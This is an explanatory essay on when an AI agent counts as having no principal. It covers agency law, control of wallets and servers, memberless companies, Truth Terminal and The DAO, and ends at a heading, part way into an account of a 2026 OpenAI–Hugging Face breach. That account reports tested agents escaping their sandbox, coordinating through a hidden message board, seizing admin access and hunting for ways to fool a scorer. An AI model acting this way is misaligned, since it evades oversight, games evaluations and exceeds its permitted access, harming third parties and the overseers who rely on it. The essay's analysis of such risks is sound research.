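# When an AI agent counts as acting without a principal: criteria, measurement and use

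## What a principal is and how an AI agent can come to lack one

An AI agent is a software system that plans and carries out tasks with little human involvement. It can browse the web, run code, buy services and send messages. Nearly every such agent acts on behalf of a person or organisation, which lawyers and economists call its principal. The principal can direct the agent and answers for what it does. Legal scholars were writing about machines with no principal by 2014, and since 2025 several groups of AI researchers have treated the idea as a practical matter.

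*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, by Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), gives the plainest case. Someone builds a system that earns enough money to pay for its own servers. The owner dies, and the system keeps running. Years later it harms a stranger, who cannot find a person to hold responsible. The paper compares the system to a ship whose owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies. Maritime law lets claimants sue the ship itself, and a court can sell it to pay the judgment. The ship still has an owner somewhere, though, while the software may have no principal at all after its owner's death.

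### What keeps running

An AI agent is built around a model, which consists of weights, the very large set of numbers that training produces. A language model on its own only turns text into more text. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) describes an agent as a model inside a scaffold. The scaffold is ordinary software that collects information from outside, puts it into a form the model can process, reads the model's output and executes the commands in it. An agent also needs accounts, with the passwords or cryptographic keys that let it log in and pay, and computing power to run the model and scaffold.

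An AI agent's parts rarely have a single owner. An agent that trades shares for a dentist might use weights belonging to an AI company, a scaffold written by volunteers, a rented server and a wallet whose keys the dentist holds. Only the dentist is the principal, because the agent trades for the dentist and not for the suppliers of its parts. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a human sponsor provides the accounts, computing and means of payment, and can easily end the agent by stopping the process or revoking the credentials.

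### Agency in law, and how much of it fits software

The standard American definition of agency comes from the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third)* (2006), a codification of judge-made law. Agency arises when one person, the principal, shows assent to another person acting on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the other person consents to do so.

Control here is a right that a principal need not be exercising at any given moment, so someone who goes on holiday for a month and reads no reports is still a principal. According to the official commentary that Desai and Riedl (2026) quote in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, the principal keeps the capacity throughout the relationship to assess the agent's performance, give instructions and end the arrangement.

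Software fails the assent requirement because a program cannot consent to anything. Kleinberger (2011) writes in a textbook on agency law that a computer program cannot be an agent, even when it serves as an intermediary. Desai and Riedl agree, and add that many of the law's ways of disciplining agents would not work on software because they rely on a human agent's fear of losing pay or being sued. Calling an AI system an "agent" is therefore an analogy. The analogy is weak for the agent but much stronger for the principal, because a person can direct a tool, profit from it and answer for the damage it does. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, considers the legal doctrine alongside the economic theory of principal–agent problems, which deals with the costs and risks of delegating work. That theory applies more easily to software, since delegation can go wrong with or without formal consent.

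*Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026), a work of speculative design built around a fictional technical standard dated 2035, lists what a principal does for an agent. The principal sets the agent's objective, funds its wallet and provides its computing, watches and corrects it, and answers for the consequences.

An agent can lose one of the things a principal provides and keep the others. Money is the easiest to replace, because an agent may earn enough of its own. A purpose can remain after the person who set it has died. For example, an instruction to earn as much as possible stays in the configuration file, although nobody is left to explain what its author meant. Qu and colleagues limit their analysis to agents of roughly this kind, which change their tactics but keep the top-level goal that a developer gave them.

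Correction is harder for an agent to do without, because no instruction covers every contingency and a principal who is present fills the gaps as they appear. Hu and Fangting predict that an agent without this attention will drift as providers retire its model and another takes its place, its memory accumulates, and the market rewards some of its habits over others. Eventually, its original objective will no longer describe what it does. Their evidence is thin and comes mostly from Spore.fun, an experiment launched in 2024 in which agents hold their own wallets and breed successors, and the successors' behaviour diverged. The mechanism Hu and Fangting propose requires no unusual assumptions, though.

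Under present law, an AI agent cannot be answerable for its own actions because, as Qu and colleagues note, legal systems do not recognise AI software as an independent legal actor. Correction and answerability are therefore a better guide to whether an agent has a principal than who pays for its servers.

### Autonomous, rogue, hidden, principal-less

An autonomous agent acts without a human approving each step, but it can still have an ordinary principal. Human agents work this way all the time, and this discretion is the reason for having an agent. Desai and Riedl imagine an assistant whose boss hands over an urgent document at 3 p.m. that must reach an office 250 miles away by 9 a.m. the next day, then picks up the phone before the assistant can ask anything. The assistant pays $150 for a courier, though other services cost $100 and $75. The boss never approved the choice, but a reasonable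 person in the assistant's position would have thought it permitted, so the assistant probably had implied authority to make it.

A rogue agent acts against or outside what its principal authorised, which is different from having no principal. Vladeck (2014), in *Machines Without Principals*, comes close to equating the two. He discussed liability for driverless cars using the example of HAL 9000, the ship's computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which kills four of the crew. He argued that the machines of 2014 were tools, however clever they looked. Their decisions followed from what people had designed into them, and people could override them, so they were the instruments of some person or company. He thought this would not be true of a machine that learns to act in ways its makers neither intended nor foresaw. In law, an employee who defies instructions and goes off on a "frolic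 and detour" has stopped acting as the employer's agent. Vladeck argued that HAL had done the same and so, "at least arguably", "became an 'agent' of no one" at some point before the killings. He set aside the possibility of a plain design fault, for which HAL's makers would be liable under existing rules.

Disobedience alone does not show that an agent has no principal. The rule behind "frolic and detour" determines whether an employer is liable for one particular wrong. An employee who causes an accident on a private errand still has a boss who can give orders the next morning. The Restatement lists the events that end an agent's authority: death, dissolution, loss of capacity, agreement, changed circumstances, revocation by the principal, renunciation by the agent, and anything a statute adds. Disobedience is not on the list. Renunciation is perhaps the nearest fit for HAL, which refuses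 to let an astronaut back on board. But HAL's stated reason is that the astronaut's plan to switch it off endangers the mission, which people had assigned to it. The astronaut does get back in, and shuts HAL down. HAL looks more like a disobedient agent that still has its principals.

Vladeck's phrase describes a real possibility, though HAL is a bad example of it. The liability problem he found hardest is a separate one. It concerns injuries that nobody can trace to any human's fault, which can happen in a driverless car with its owner in the front seat.

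In the *Hyperdimensional* essay *On the Loose*, Ball (2026) distinguishes rogue agents from what Qu and colleagues call self-sovereign agents, which are AI systems that sustain their own operation without ongoing human participation. The agents in the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident broke into another company's network without anyone's approval, but their weights never left OpenAI's computers, so Ball counts them as rogue but not sovereign. A sovereign agent in Ball's sense pays its own operating costs and can't be shut down from any single location. Ball expects some sovereign agents to obey the law and do useful work, and these would not be rogue.

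A self-sovereign agent can still have a principal. Qu and colleagues describe an arrangement in which every copy of an agent keeps a private wallet and pays its developer a kind of tax on any surplus above a threshold. The agent needs no one's help, but it still works for the developer. An agent can also lack a principal without being self-sovereign, as when a weak agent's owner pays five years' server rent in advance and then dies without heirs.

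A hidden principal is one who exists but whom outsiders cannot identify. Agency law calls such a principal "unidentified" if the other side of a deal knows that the agent represents someone but not whom, and "undisclosed" if the other side does not know that there is a principal. As Desai and Riedl explain, the law makes the agent a party to the contract so that the other side has someone to hold responsible. This does not work when the agent is software, because the other side still has no one to hold responsible.

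An agent with a hidden principal can look identical from outside to an agent with none, and Leibo and colleagues mention ownerless systems and systems with unidentifiable owners together. The difference may not matter to a stranger the agent has injured, but a hidden principal can still change the agent's instructions and spend what it has earned. If investigators find the principal, the injured may also have someone to pay them. Under the Restatement, an undisclosed principal can be liable for people's losses if the principal knew that an agent without authority might be misleading them and took no reasonable steps to warn them.

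An AI agent is principal-less when no person or organisation is currently its principal. The term describes the agent's situation, not how it behaves. For example, a trading system that keeps following its owner's instructions exactly after she dies may be principal-less, but it is not rogue.

### How an agent loses its principal

An AI agent most clearly comes to lack a principal when the principal dies. Under the Restatement, a principal's death ends the agent's authority only once the agent has notice of it. The Montana Code Annotated (2023), in *Circumstances That Terminate Agency Not Coupled With Interest*, likewise ends the agency as to everyone who has notice. The notice requirement works well for a human agent, who may have signed a contract in good faith before learning of the death. It is much less clear what would count as giving notice to a program.

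A principal's death alone is not enough to leave an agent without one, because an heir or executor may take over the role. Hu and Fangting imagine a family who hold the death certificate, the will and a court order but have no address to serve them to. An agent can also lose a principal that is an organisation, as when a company dissolves. A decentralised autonomous organisation, whose members run shared funds by votes on a blockchain, may never formally dissolve, but its members may lose interest until no vote reaches a quorum.

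An owner who is alive and willing to direct an agent may lose the key, the secret phrase that gives access to it. Hu and Fangting class the agent as principal-less from then on. That seems too strong, because the owner has lost only the practical power to direct the agent, and still has the right to do so and, very likely, responsibility for it.

An agent can also lose its principal through abandonment, when the operator stops caring about it or disappears. In a rough parallel, an agent's authority lapses under agency law when the agent should realize from the circumstances that the principal would no longer want it to act. Hu and Fangting compare abandoned agents to domestic animals gone feral. Because owners are responsible for the harm their animals do but nobody is responsible once the animals are feral, owners have a reason to abandon them and legislators have a reason to punish abandonment.

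Accident is not the only concern, because some people may release agents on purpose. Qu and colleagues expect certain developers to release agents with independent wallets as open-ended experiments, much as Bitcoin began, and expect such agents to be hard to trace to their builders. Ball reports meeting people, some of them well funded, who say they intend to release swarms of self-sovereign agents, either as performance art or because they believe mere computation can never be unsafe. They may not act on those intentions.

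The last way an agent can come to lack a principal is by escaping. Ball thinks an agent might escape while a company is training or testing it, or might break away from ordinary commercial use and then obtain its own computing power. The developer still exists, is probably solvent and is presumably looking for the agent, so an escaped agent starts out rogue. It becomes principal-less only if the developer's right to direct it becomes unenforceable in practice and the law also stops treating the developer as responsible. Courts have little reason to release the developer from that responsibility.

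Of these routes, only death or dissolution with no successor removes the principal altogether. The others all leave someone a court might still hold accountable. In those cases, whether the agent counts as having no principal depends partly on a legal decision about that person, so examining the software can't settle the question.

### Four criteria, and what they have to measure

Four criteria for recognising a principal-less agent follow fairly directly from the account that Qu and colleagues give of self-sovereignty:

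- The agent controls its own resources: it, and no human, has the practical power to use its money, keys and computing or to deny their use.
- No human can halt it, in the sense of stopping every running copy and keeping them all stopped.
- It is self-funding, so that its own income covers all its operating costs over a stated period with no outside subsidy.
- It persists: the agent, or copies descended from it, keeps running after the authority to run it has lapsed.

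The criteria cover only three of the four things a principal supplies. Self-funding concerns money, control of resources and resistance to halting concern correction, and persistence concerns whether the agent still has anyone's permission. No criterion measures answerability, so an agent could meet the first three criteria and still regularly send its developer a share of the profits.

A second difficulty is that it can be unclear what kind of fact a criterion describes. "No human can halt it" might mean that the agent could evade a shutdown if it tried, that it tends to try, or that no one is able to halt it today. The first is a capability, which Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young define as something a model would usually succeed at if it tried. The second is a propensity, or behavioural tendency, which they treat as distinct. A model that knows how to explain the making of a bioweapon but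 reliably refuses has the capability without the propensity. The third is a condition, meaning the agent's current situation.

Evaluators mostly test capability and, increasingly, propensity. The EU's code of practice for AI providers already requires them to examine a model's propensities as well as its capabilities, according to a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Testing one cannot replace testing the other. *PropensityBench* (2025), a set of tests of what models would do if they had dangerous tools, found that general capability was largely independent of the propensity to behave safely.

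Propensity is also hard to measure. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young describe a test in which a model is told it will be retired tomorrow and asked whether it would secretly copy itself. A working agent would have to infer its retirement from lunch plans, a cheerful email about an upgrade and a directory of files, and they doubt that the model's answer predicts what the agent would do. They call their evidence preliminary. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also warns that propensity findings based on past data become outdated when an agent can meet any number of unknown counterparties, and evaluators then have to rely on capability instead.

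Neither kind of test can show whether an agent lacks a principal. Suppose two people run identical copies of one agent, with the same weights, scaffold and bank balance, and one of them dies without heirs. Every laboratory test will give the same result for both copies, though only one lacks a principal. A trigger, meaning a stated condition that sets off a legal duty, an investigation or a restriction, needs to depend on that difference. Ball thinks that today's leading systems may well already have the capabilities for self-sovereignty. If so, a trigger based on capability would catch many agents with attentive owners and miss a weak agent that has no principal but still runs on a prepaid server. The relevant facts are mostly about people, such as who holds the keys this week and whether that person is alive, and the agent's activity may not reveal them. Hu and Fangting observe that nothing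 on a blockchain marks the moment when the principal is gone, since the wallet still makes payments and the program still runs.

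## Control over resources

Qu and colleagues define "resource autonomy" as the ability to acquire, manage and spend enough money, computing power and paid services to keep running without a fixed human sponsor. This definition doesn't address whether people can also control those resources. An agent could satisfy it even if its developer kept a copy of the wallet key and could empty the wallet at any time. The criterion of resource control is stricter because it also requires that no human can use the resources or withhold them.

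### Title, possession and effective control

Title is the legal right to a resource. Possession of a digital resource means having its password or cryptographic key. Effective control is the practical power to use a resource or deny its use, regardless of who has title. For example, a charity has title to the money in its bank account, while its treasurer has the password. The treasurer, the trustees and the bank share effective control, because the treasurer can pay bills, the trustees can have the bank remove the treasurer from the account, and the bank can freeze the account.

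Legal ownership is not a useful test of an AI agent's control over resources. The law does not let software own anything, so every agent would fail, no matter how firmly it controlled its money. Xu (2026), in *The Agent Economy*, wants agents to become economic peers of humans but accepts that today's agents depend on a person who holds the legal identity, the bank account or the keys.

Possessing a key comes closer to control, but a key is only a long number, and the agent may not have the only copy. If the agent keeps its key in a file on a rented server, anyone with administrator access to the server can probably read it. People can also have control without possession. An owner who has forgotten the hosting password can usually reset it by email and then cancel the server.

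An evaluator can establish who has effective control by asking who can spend each resource, who can withhold it from the agent, and who can take it back for themselves. The last two powers often belong to different parties. For example, a hosting company can suspend an agent's server without gaining any of the agent's money.

### What an agent needs, and who can cut it off

These are the usual answers for an agent without special arrangements:

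| Resource | Who can spend or use it | Who can withhold it | Who can take it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank balance | The account holder and anyone the holder authorises | The bank, the holder | The holder |
| Rented computing | Anyone with the login | The host, the account holder | The host |
| Model access over the internet | Anyone with an access key | The company running the model | The same company |
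| Downloaded model weights | Anyone with a copy and a large enough computer | Whoever controls that computer | Nobody, once copies have spread |
| Accounts on platforms | Anyone with the login | The platform | The platform, or whoever controls the recovery email |
| Data and memory | Anyone who can read the storage | The host, anyone with deletion rights | Nobody, if other copies exist |

Computing is the hardest of these resources for an agent to secure, because the machine is always in somebody's building. Qu and colleagues call computing the choke point for an agent that has money but depends on one host, or on an account that requires proof of identity. The host can switch off the machine however much money the agent has.

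Accounts are nearly as fragile. An earlier version of the same paper by Qu and colleagues lists identity checks, CAPTCHAs, QR-code logins and rules against automated use as obstacles. A platform that identifies an agent as non-human may ban it.

Some sellers of model access, including OpenRouter and AI/ML API, accept cryptocurrency. An agent can therefore pay them without a bank, though they can still refuse to serve it. A refusal matters less if the agent can quickly buy the same access from a competitor.

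Suppliers also make the phrase "no human" hard to apply, because nearly every business has a landlord, a bank or a host that could cut it off but is not its principal. The power to withdraw an agent's resources is evidence that the agent has a principal when an owner holds that power, but not when a supplier does.

### How wallets and sealed hardware change the answers

A cryptographic wallet lets its user hold and spend currency without a bank. Software picks a very large random number, the private key, and computes an address from it. Anyone can send currency to the address. The computers that maintain the blockchain, a shared public ledger, accept a payment from the address only if it carries a signature made with the private key, and they do not check who or what made the signature. Anyone with a copy of the key can therefore spend the money, and stolen money is usually lost for good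 because payments are irreversible.

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) lists the claim that a wallet makes an agent autonomous among the field's misconceptions. A wallet lets software pay without a human approving each payment, which the paper calls automation. Ordinary financial systems can offer that too, and the operator can still shut down the model or the machines.

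An agent's control over its money also depends on the currency it holds. Qu and colleagues observe that nobody can disable a wallet at the level of the network's own rules, but some currencies can be frozen inside it. Bitcoin and ether have no issuer who could do this. A stablecoin is a token that a company undertakes to keep worth a dollar, and the largest issuers have built in a function that freezes any address they choose. An agent whose address is frozen can still sign a payment with its key, but the payment fails. Some issuers can also, in effect, take the money back by destroying the frozen coins and issuing replacements to someone else.

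A multi-signature wallet spreads the power to spend across several keys. Suppose there are $n$ keys, any $m$ of which can authorise a payment, and the agent alone holds $a$ of them while humans hold the remaining $h = n - a$. The agent can spend on its own if $a \geq m$. The humans, acting together, can empty the wallet if $h \geq m$, and can block the agent if $a < m$. The agent meets the criterion only if

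$$a \geq m \quad \text{and} \quad h < m.$$

In a wallet that needs two signatures out of three, an agent with one key can do nothing alone, while an agent with two keys has full control. In a wallet where either of two keys is enough, an agent with one key can spend freely but fails the criterion, because the human with the other key can take everything. If a wallet lets an administrator replace the signers, an evaluator should treat that administrator as holding $m$ keys.

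This arithmetic doesn't help if someone has secretly copied the agent's key. A trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a processor where a program can run without the machine's operator reading its memory, is meant to prevent that. The program generates the private key inside this area, so no one sees it. The chip then issues an attestation, a signed certificate that identifies the running program by a fingerprint of its code. An outsider can check that the fingerprint matches the published code, and whether that code contains a command to export the key or obey an owner. If it contains neither, and nobody can replace the code, only the agent can spend the money.

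Sealed hardware protects secrets and prevents tampering, but the operator can still turn the machine off. If the key to the money exists only in the sealed chip, an operator who disconnects the chip permanently cannot take the money, but prevents anyone else from spending it.

A subtler method is the rollback attack, described by Allen and colleagues, in which the operator interrupts the program and restores an earlier saved state, erasing whatever the agent has stored in memory since. An agent that has lost its record of paying a bill might pay it again. Designers can use several machines or a blockchain to confirm which state is the latest, but the survey reports that such designs are often flawed and that correct ones may be slow. Sealed hardware also cannot detect false information on a genuine website, so a person who knows what the agent reads may be able to steer its spending without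 access to the key.

### Companies with no members

Software cannot hold title, but a company can, and the law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that American law already allows a company with no humans in it. His argument uses the limited liability company, or LLC, whose owners are known as members. Yampolskiy (2018), in *Human Indignity*, reproduces the steps as the law professor Lynn LoPucki summarised them:

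1. One person forms an LLC and is its only member.
2. That person adopts an operating agreement, the private contract that governs the company.
3. The agreement commits the company to do whatever an autonomous system determines.
4. The person withdraws, leaving the company with no members.

The company can still own property and make contracts, and the software makes the company's decisions. In *Memberless legal entities operated by autonomous systems*, a Swiss-law reply to Bayern, Häusermann describes the LLC as owning the autonomous system too.

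In *Algorithmic Entities*, LoPucki accepts the argument but is alarmed by it, fearing that American governments cannot find out who controls the companies they charter. LoPucki thinks regulation is virtually impossible because jurisdictions compete for company registrations and companies can move easily. In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, LoPucki adds that forming a company in some places takes as little as an hour and seventy dollars, so an algorithm could have copies of itself in three jurisdictions, and a court that revoked one charter would not affect the others.

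One objection is that company statutes commonly dissolve an LLC once its last member has gone. Bayern replies on the Oxford Law Blogs (2019) that New York's statute lets an LLC exist without members for 180 days "or such other period" as the operating agreement provides. The agreement could presumably set a period of a century. Lawyers tend to respond that a court would call this result absurd or find that the legislature never intended it, and Bayern (2019) answers them at length in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* The dispute is largely about how judges would rule, and Bayern's reading of the statute seems stronger than his critics' confidence that courts would ignore its wording.

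In *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) recall a 2023 essay, co-written by Nay, which argued that the laws of several states do not clearly prevent an AI agent from operating a company. This is a weaker claim than saying the laws permit it, and Nay has a commercial interest in the subject as head of the company Norm Ai.

Even if Bayern is right, a memberless company solves only the problem of title. The bank can still freeze the company's account, and the host can still suspend its server. Having no members does remove one way for a human to get the money back, since nobody can demand a member's share of the profits. But the software needs no particular ability for the legal steps to work. Yampolskiy points out that a few "if" statements or a random decision generator would be enough. A company run by such a generator could hold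 title to a million dollars without the generator controlling the money in any useful sense.

The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026) would create an "Artificial Intelligence Company" managed by an AI agent. Quinn (2026) reports in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* that the proposal was still a draft in November 2026 and had not been introduced in the legislature. The company would have exactly one member, either an individual or a human-owned Delaware business, and would dissolve if it had none. The member could change the agent's training, withdraw money as long as the company kept enough capital, or dissolve the company at will. Applicants would also have to swear that they are technically able to terminate the agent.

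An agent managing such a company would fail the criterion despite having wide spending power. The member could end the company's ordinary business at once by dissolving it, but getting the remaining money out could take months, because creditors must be paid first and those who receive formal notice have at least 120 days to claim.

### Truth Terminal

Truth Terminal is a chatbot often described as a rich AI. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons* explains that Ayrey, a researcher, built it on Llama 70b, a model with downloadable weights, and gave it limited freedom to post on X. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen sent it about $50,000 in bitcoin. That October its posts inspired a cryptocurrency token, Goatseus Maximus, and admirers sent the chatbot many other tokens. CryptoRank later reported that it held more than 500 kinds of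 token, worth $43 million on paper.

It is unclear who legally owns these assets. Ayrey wrote that he would transfer the wallet to a trust or similar legal entity, and CryptoRank reports that by early 2025 he had decided to set up a foundation. Until such an entity takes over, Ayrey is the most likely owner, though the donors may have thought they were giving to the bot. When Andreessen's bitcoin arrived, the Daily Dot wrote that it had gone "to the bot—or to Ayrey" and could not tell whether the agent was using the wallet. The blockchain showed that someone had moved most of the money through a series of other wallets, but not who had moved it.

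It is clearer who can move the assets. ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal Founder* relays a post in which Ayrey says he manages the wallet. All Global News' *Truth Terminal*, an unsigned article and a weak source, says instead that withdrawals from the wallet holding Andreessen's grant need approval from both Ayrey and a "Truth Terminal council". The two accounts may describe different wallets or different dates. Humans approve the payments in both accounts, so a council that could stop Ayrey from spending the money alone would still not give the bot control.

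The bot does seem to influence decisions. Before the grant, it asked Andreessen for a better processor, $10,000 to $15,000 for further training, and a stipend for its creator. Ayrey promised to leave its holdings alone until there was a transparent way to govern them. Jakobson reports in *Truth Terminal Founder Sells its Fartcoin Holdings to Secure AI’s Future* that Ayrey later sold the bot's holdings of one token privately, on condition that the buyer hold them responsibly. Even if Ayrey granted the bot's every wish, he would still have effective control, because he could stop at any time.

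Truth Terminal therefore fails the criterion, and its wealth on paper overstates its resources. CryptoRank notes that selling many of the tokens would more or less kill the projects behind them, so the $43 million would not buy $43 million of server time. The base model is probably the only thing it needs that no human can take back, and anyone can download it.

### Measuring control

A workable measure is the share of the resources an agent needs that no human can withdraw within a set time. The evaluator first fixes a running period, such as the next 30 days, and a withdrawal time, such as 24 hours. For each resource $i$, let $c_i$ be the market cost of what the agent needs over the running period. Let $f_i$ be the fraction of that need the agent could still meet, including by buying from someone else, after people had spent the withdrawal time using every power they have. The score is

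$$S = \frac{\sum_i c_i f_i}{\sum_i c_i}.$$

The evaluator should calculate the score twice, once counting only the powers of the agent's owner and associates, and once counting everyone's, including hosts and currency issuers. The evaluator should also report the lowest single $f_i$ with each score, because an agent with plenty of money and no computer cannot run. Weighting by cost also understates the importance of cheap essentials, such as the password to the one account through which the agent receives all its work.

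A hypothetical agent needs $600 of server time and $400 for data and network fees over the next 30 days. Mara, who set it up, has the login to its hosting account and can cancel the server in minutes. The agent could not rent another without her identity documents. Its wallet contains $250 in ether and $150 in a stablecoin, and the key exists only inside a sealed chip. Mara can withdraw the server but apparently not the wallet, so the owner score is $400 out of $1,000, or 40%. The stablecoin's issuer can freeze the $150 in stablecoin, which lowers the score against everyone to 25%. The lowest $f_i$ is zero in both cases because Mara can cut off all the server time.

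Both scores fall to zero if the sealed chip is inside the server Mara rents, because cancelling the server would then cut off the wallet as well. If the agent had instead rented the server itself, in cryptocurrency, from a host that asks for no identification, and Mara had no login, the owner score would be 100%. The score against everyone would still be zero, because the host could suspend the machine.

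That last agent fails the criterion as strictly worded, but so would most companies. A high owner score is the better sign that a principal has lost control of the resources. The score against everyone is more useful for finding out whether anybody could cut the agent off.

Granting an agent spending power does not raise either score. Quinn reports that Luna, an AI agent, decides on stock and prices and hires staff at Andon Market, a San Francisco shop that opened in April 2026 as an experiment. A human shop manager can have all of those powers and lose them at short notice. Qu and colleagues describe a similar case, a shared wallet from which every copy of an agent draws money and the developer can withdraw all of it. An agent with a company card and a million-dollar limit scores zero on that money if its owner can cancel the card, so an agent with $50 that nobody else can reach scores higher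 on its money.

To find the numbers, an evaluator would start with an audit of permissions, listing every credential the agent uses and everyone who can reset, revoke or override it: account administrators, owners of recovery emails, wallet signers, and anyone able to replace the program in a sealed chip. A blockchain usually shows publicly whether a token's issuer can freeze it, and often how many signatures a wallet needs, but not who holds the keys.

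The audit should end with a trial withdrawal. With the owner's consent, someone tries to move a small sum, revoke an access key and suspend a spare server without the agent's cooperation, and times each attempt. Success proves that a human has control, but failure is much weaker evidence that no human does, since the person may have used the wrong route or may not have wanted to succeed. The trial also can't detect a copy of a key that someone has kept but not used. Only an attested key, generated in sealed hardware by code the evaluator has read, gives good evidence that no such copy exists.

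## Whether any human can halt the agent

To halt an agent, someone has to stop every running copy and keep them all stopped. Switching off one server may not be enough, because copies may be running elsewhere or the agent may start again later on another machine. Whether a human can halt the agent depends on who is trying, what means and how much time they have, and whether they know it is running.

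### Which human, by what means, how fast

Suppose a bookkeeping agent runs on a rented server in Dublin for a shopkeeper in Cork. The shopkeeper can cancel the server, the hosting company can switch it off, and an Irish court can order either of them to act. If the shopkeeper loses her password, she can no longer halt the agent, but the hosting company still can. If she had placed ten copies with ten hosts, the hosts could halt the agent only by acting together.

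Some ways of halting an agent stop more of its activity than others. The shopkeeper might type a command that the scaffold obeys, end the process, or revoke the agent's passwords. Revoking passwords cuts the agent off from some services but leaves the model running. Letting its money run out is weaker still. Hu and Fangting point out that an agent on a blockchain with an empty wallet is only frozen, and anyone who sends it money can revive it, even decades later. A host could also stop one bad agent by cutting the power to a whole data centre, but this would very rarely justify the disruption.

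How quickly a human can halt an agent has to be judged against how quickly the agent can do harm. In the July 2026 breach of the company Hugging Face, a group of AI agents went from running commands on one server to having administrator-level access across several clusters of machines in under 13 hours. A halt that took two days would have come too late.

To halt an agent, a person must also know that it needs halting. Someone who can shut an agent down may not have noticed that it is misbehaving, or may have read about the damage in the news without realising that their agent caused it.

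### The right to stop an agent and the power to stop it

Under agency law, a principal keeps the right to end the arrangement even without the means to stop the agent. For example, a shopkeeper who has lost her password still has the right to stop her agent, while a thief who finds the password can stop it but has no right to. A host can also stop the agent, but its contract with the customer governs when it may do so. A court can order a halt but needs somebody who can carry it out.

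Being a principal depends on having the right to halt the agent, but this criterion measures whether anyone has the power to do so, and either can easily exist without the other. For example, an agent whose owner prepaid its server rent and then died without heirs has no principal, but the host's staff could delete it in a few minutes if anyone asked them to.

Suppose Ines launches a trading agent whose program runs on a blockchain. It buys its model's answers from a network of independent computers, a kind of service that Hu and Fangting say is already on sale. Ines receives the profits and can choose which markets the agent trades in, but she can't withdraw it from all of them, which would be nearly as good as a stop command. The program has no stop command, and its keys are in sealed hardware that she can't open. Ines is still the agent's principal, even though she can't halt it, because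 she directs it, profits from it and would have to answer for it in court.

The people who deal with Ines's agent could still isolate it, though it would keep running. Hu and Fangting expect control of such agents to move to the edges of the blockchain, where websites can delist them, currency issuers can freeze their coins and data services can refuse them data. They call this quarantine, and it limits what an agent can do to others.

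### The DAO

The best-known attempt to undo what a program had done on a blockchain followed an attack on The DAO, an investment fund that had no managers and involved no AI. Its rules were a program on the Ethereum blockchain. In the spring of 2016 it raised about $150 million worth of ether, Ethereum's currency. On 17 June an attacker exploited a flaw in the program and began moving out roughly a third of the money, but the fund's rules kept the attacker from withdrawing it for about four weeks.

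Nobody could switch the program off or reverse the payments, so Ethereum's developers wrote a new version of the network's software that moved the money to where investors could reclaim it. They asked everyone who ran a computer on the network to install it, and the change took effect on 20 July. Some people refused, arguing that a ledger is not permanent if its users can rewrite it to rescue one fund. They continued running the old version, now called Ethereum Classic, on which the attacker kept the money.

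Hu and Fangting cite The DAO as proof that halting a single program required a contested change to the entire network. Strictly speaking, the change took the program's money but did not stop the program. Still, the case illustrates fairly well what "no human can halt it" would mean in practice for an agent on a blockchain. No one could halt the agent alone, but a large enough group could if they were willing to split the network. The people who changed the network in The DAO's case had nearly five weeks to act, mostly because the fund's own rules imposed a waiting period, and a great deal of money was at stake. They seem very unlikely to do it again for one misbehaving trading agent.

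An AI agent that runs on a large language model is in one respect easier to halt than The DAO was. The DAO's whole program was small enough to run on the blockchain, but a large language model needs far more computing power than a blockchain can supply, so it has to run on machines whose owners can turn them off.

### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, several hundred AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report, published that August, is the fullest account. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives an outside view of how the agents behaved. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at the safety group Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI, unpaid, and analysed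 about 1,300 agent transcripts, largely with AI tools that they describe as often unreliable. They were not asked to examine OpenAI's response, so the account of when the company noticed and what it did next comes mostly from OpenAI.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block such work to measure the models' full ability. It intended each agent to run in a sandbox, with no access to the internet or the other agents. About 95% of the agents in the attack used an unreleased research model, and nearly all the rest used GPT-5.6 Sol.

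No model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of those 198 are probably impossible. Agents given these tasks looked for ways to cheat and found they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages. Of the tasks they discussed, 93% were from the unsolved set. Wijk and colleagues count about 1,200 agents on this improvised message board, of which roughly 700 joined the attack.

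The reviewers found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how to fool an automated scorer, whereas OpenAI's report describes them as looking for solutions to steal. Within hours the agents had worked out how to calculate the answer to any task, but they assumed in their reasoning that the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify answers obtained that way. As far as the reviewers could tell, OpenAI was not using a scorer that read transcripts, so the agents could have submitted the calculated answers and passed.

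#### The chances to stop earlier

OpenAI had several chances to halt the agents before they reached Hugging Face. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool flagged agents scanning the internal network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found the message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that the on-call staff advised there was no need to stop the run.

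On 4 July the agents' traffic crashed the package store. The next day responders discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. The responders therefore took the store offline, built a new one and blocked the routes the agents had used. The cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. By 00:06 UTC on 8 July, agents had reached the public internet again, and by the end of that day they had a new message board.

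The July repair therefore interrupted the agents but did not halt them. OpenAI replaced the machine they were misusing, then restarted the tests with the same models. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand the significance of the agents' messages to one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* adds that the company at first understood the later breach mainly as a security issue too. Responders who treat the problem as a software vulnerability are likely to think that patching it is enough.

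#### The attack and the end of it

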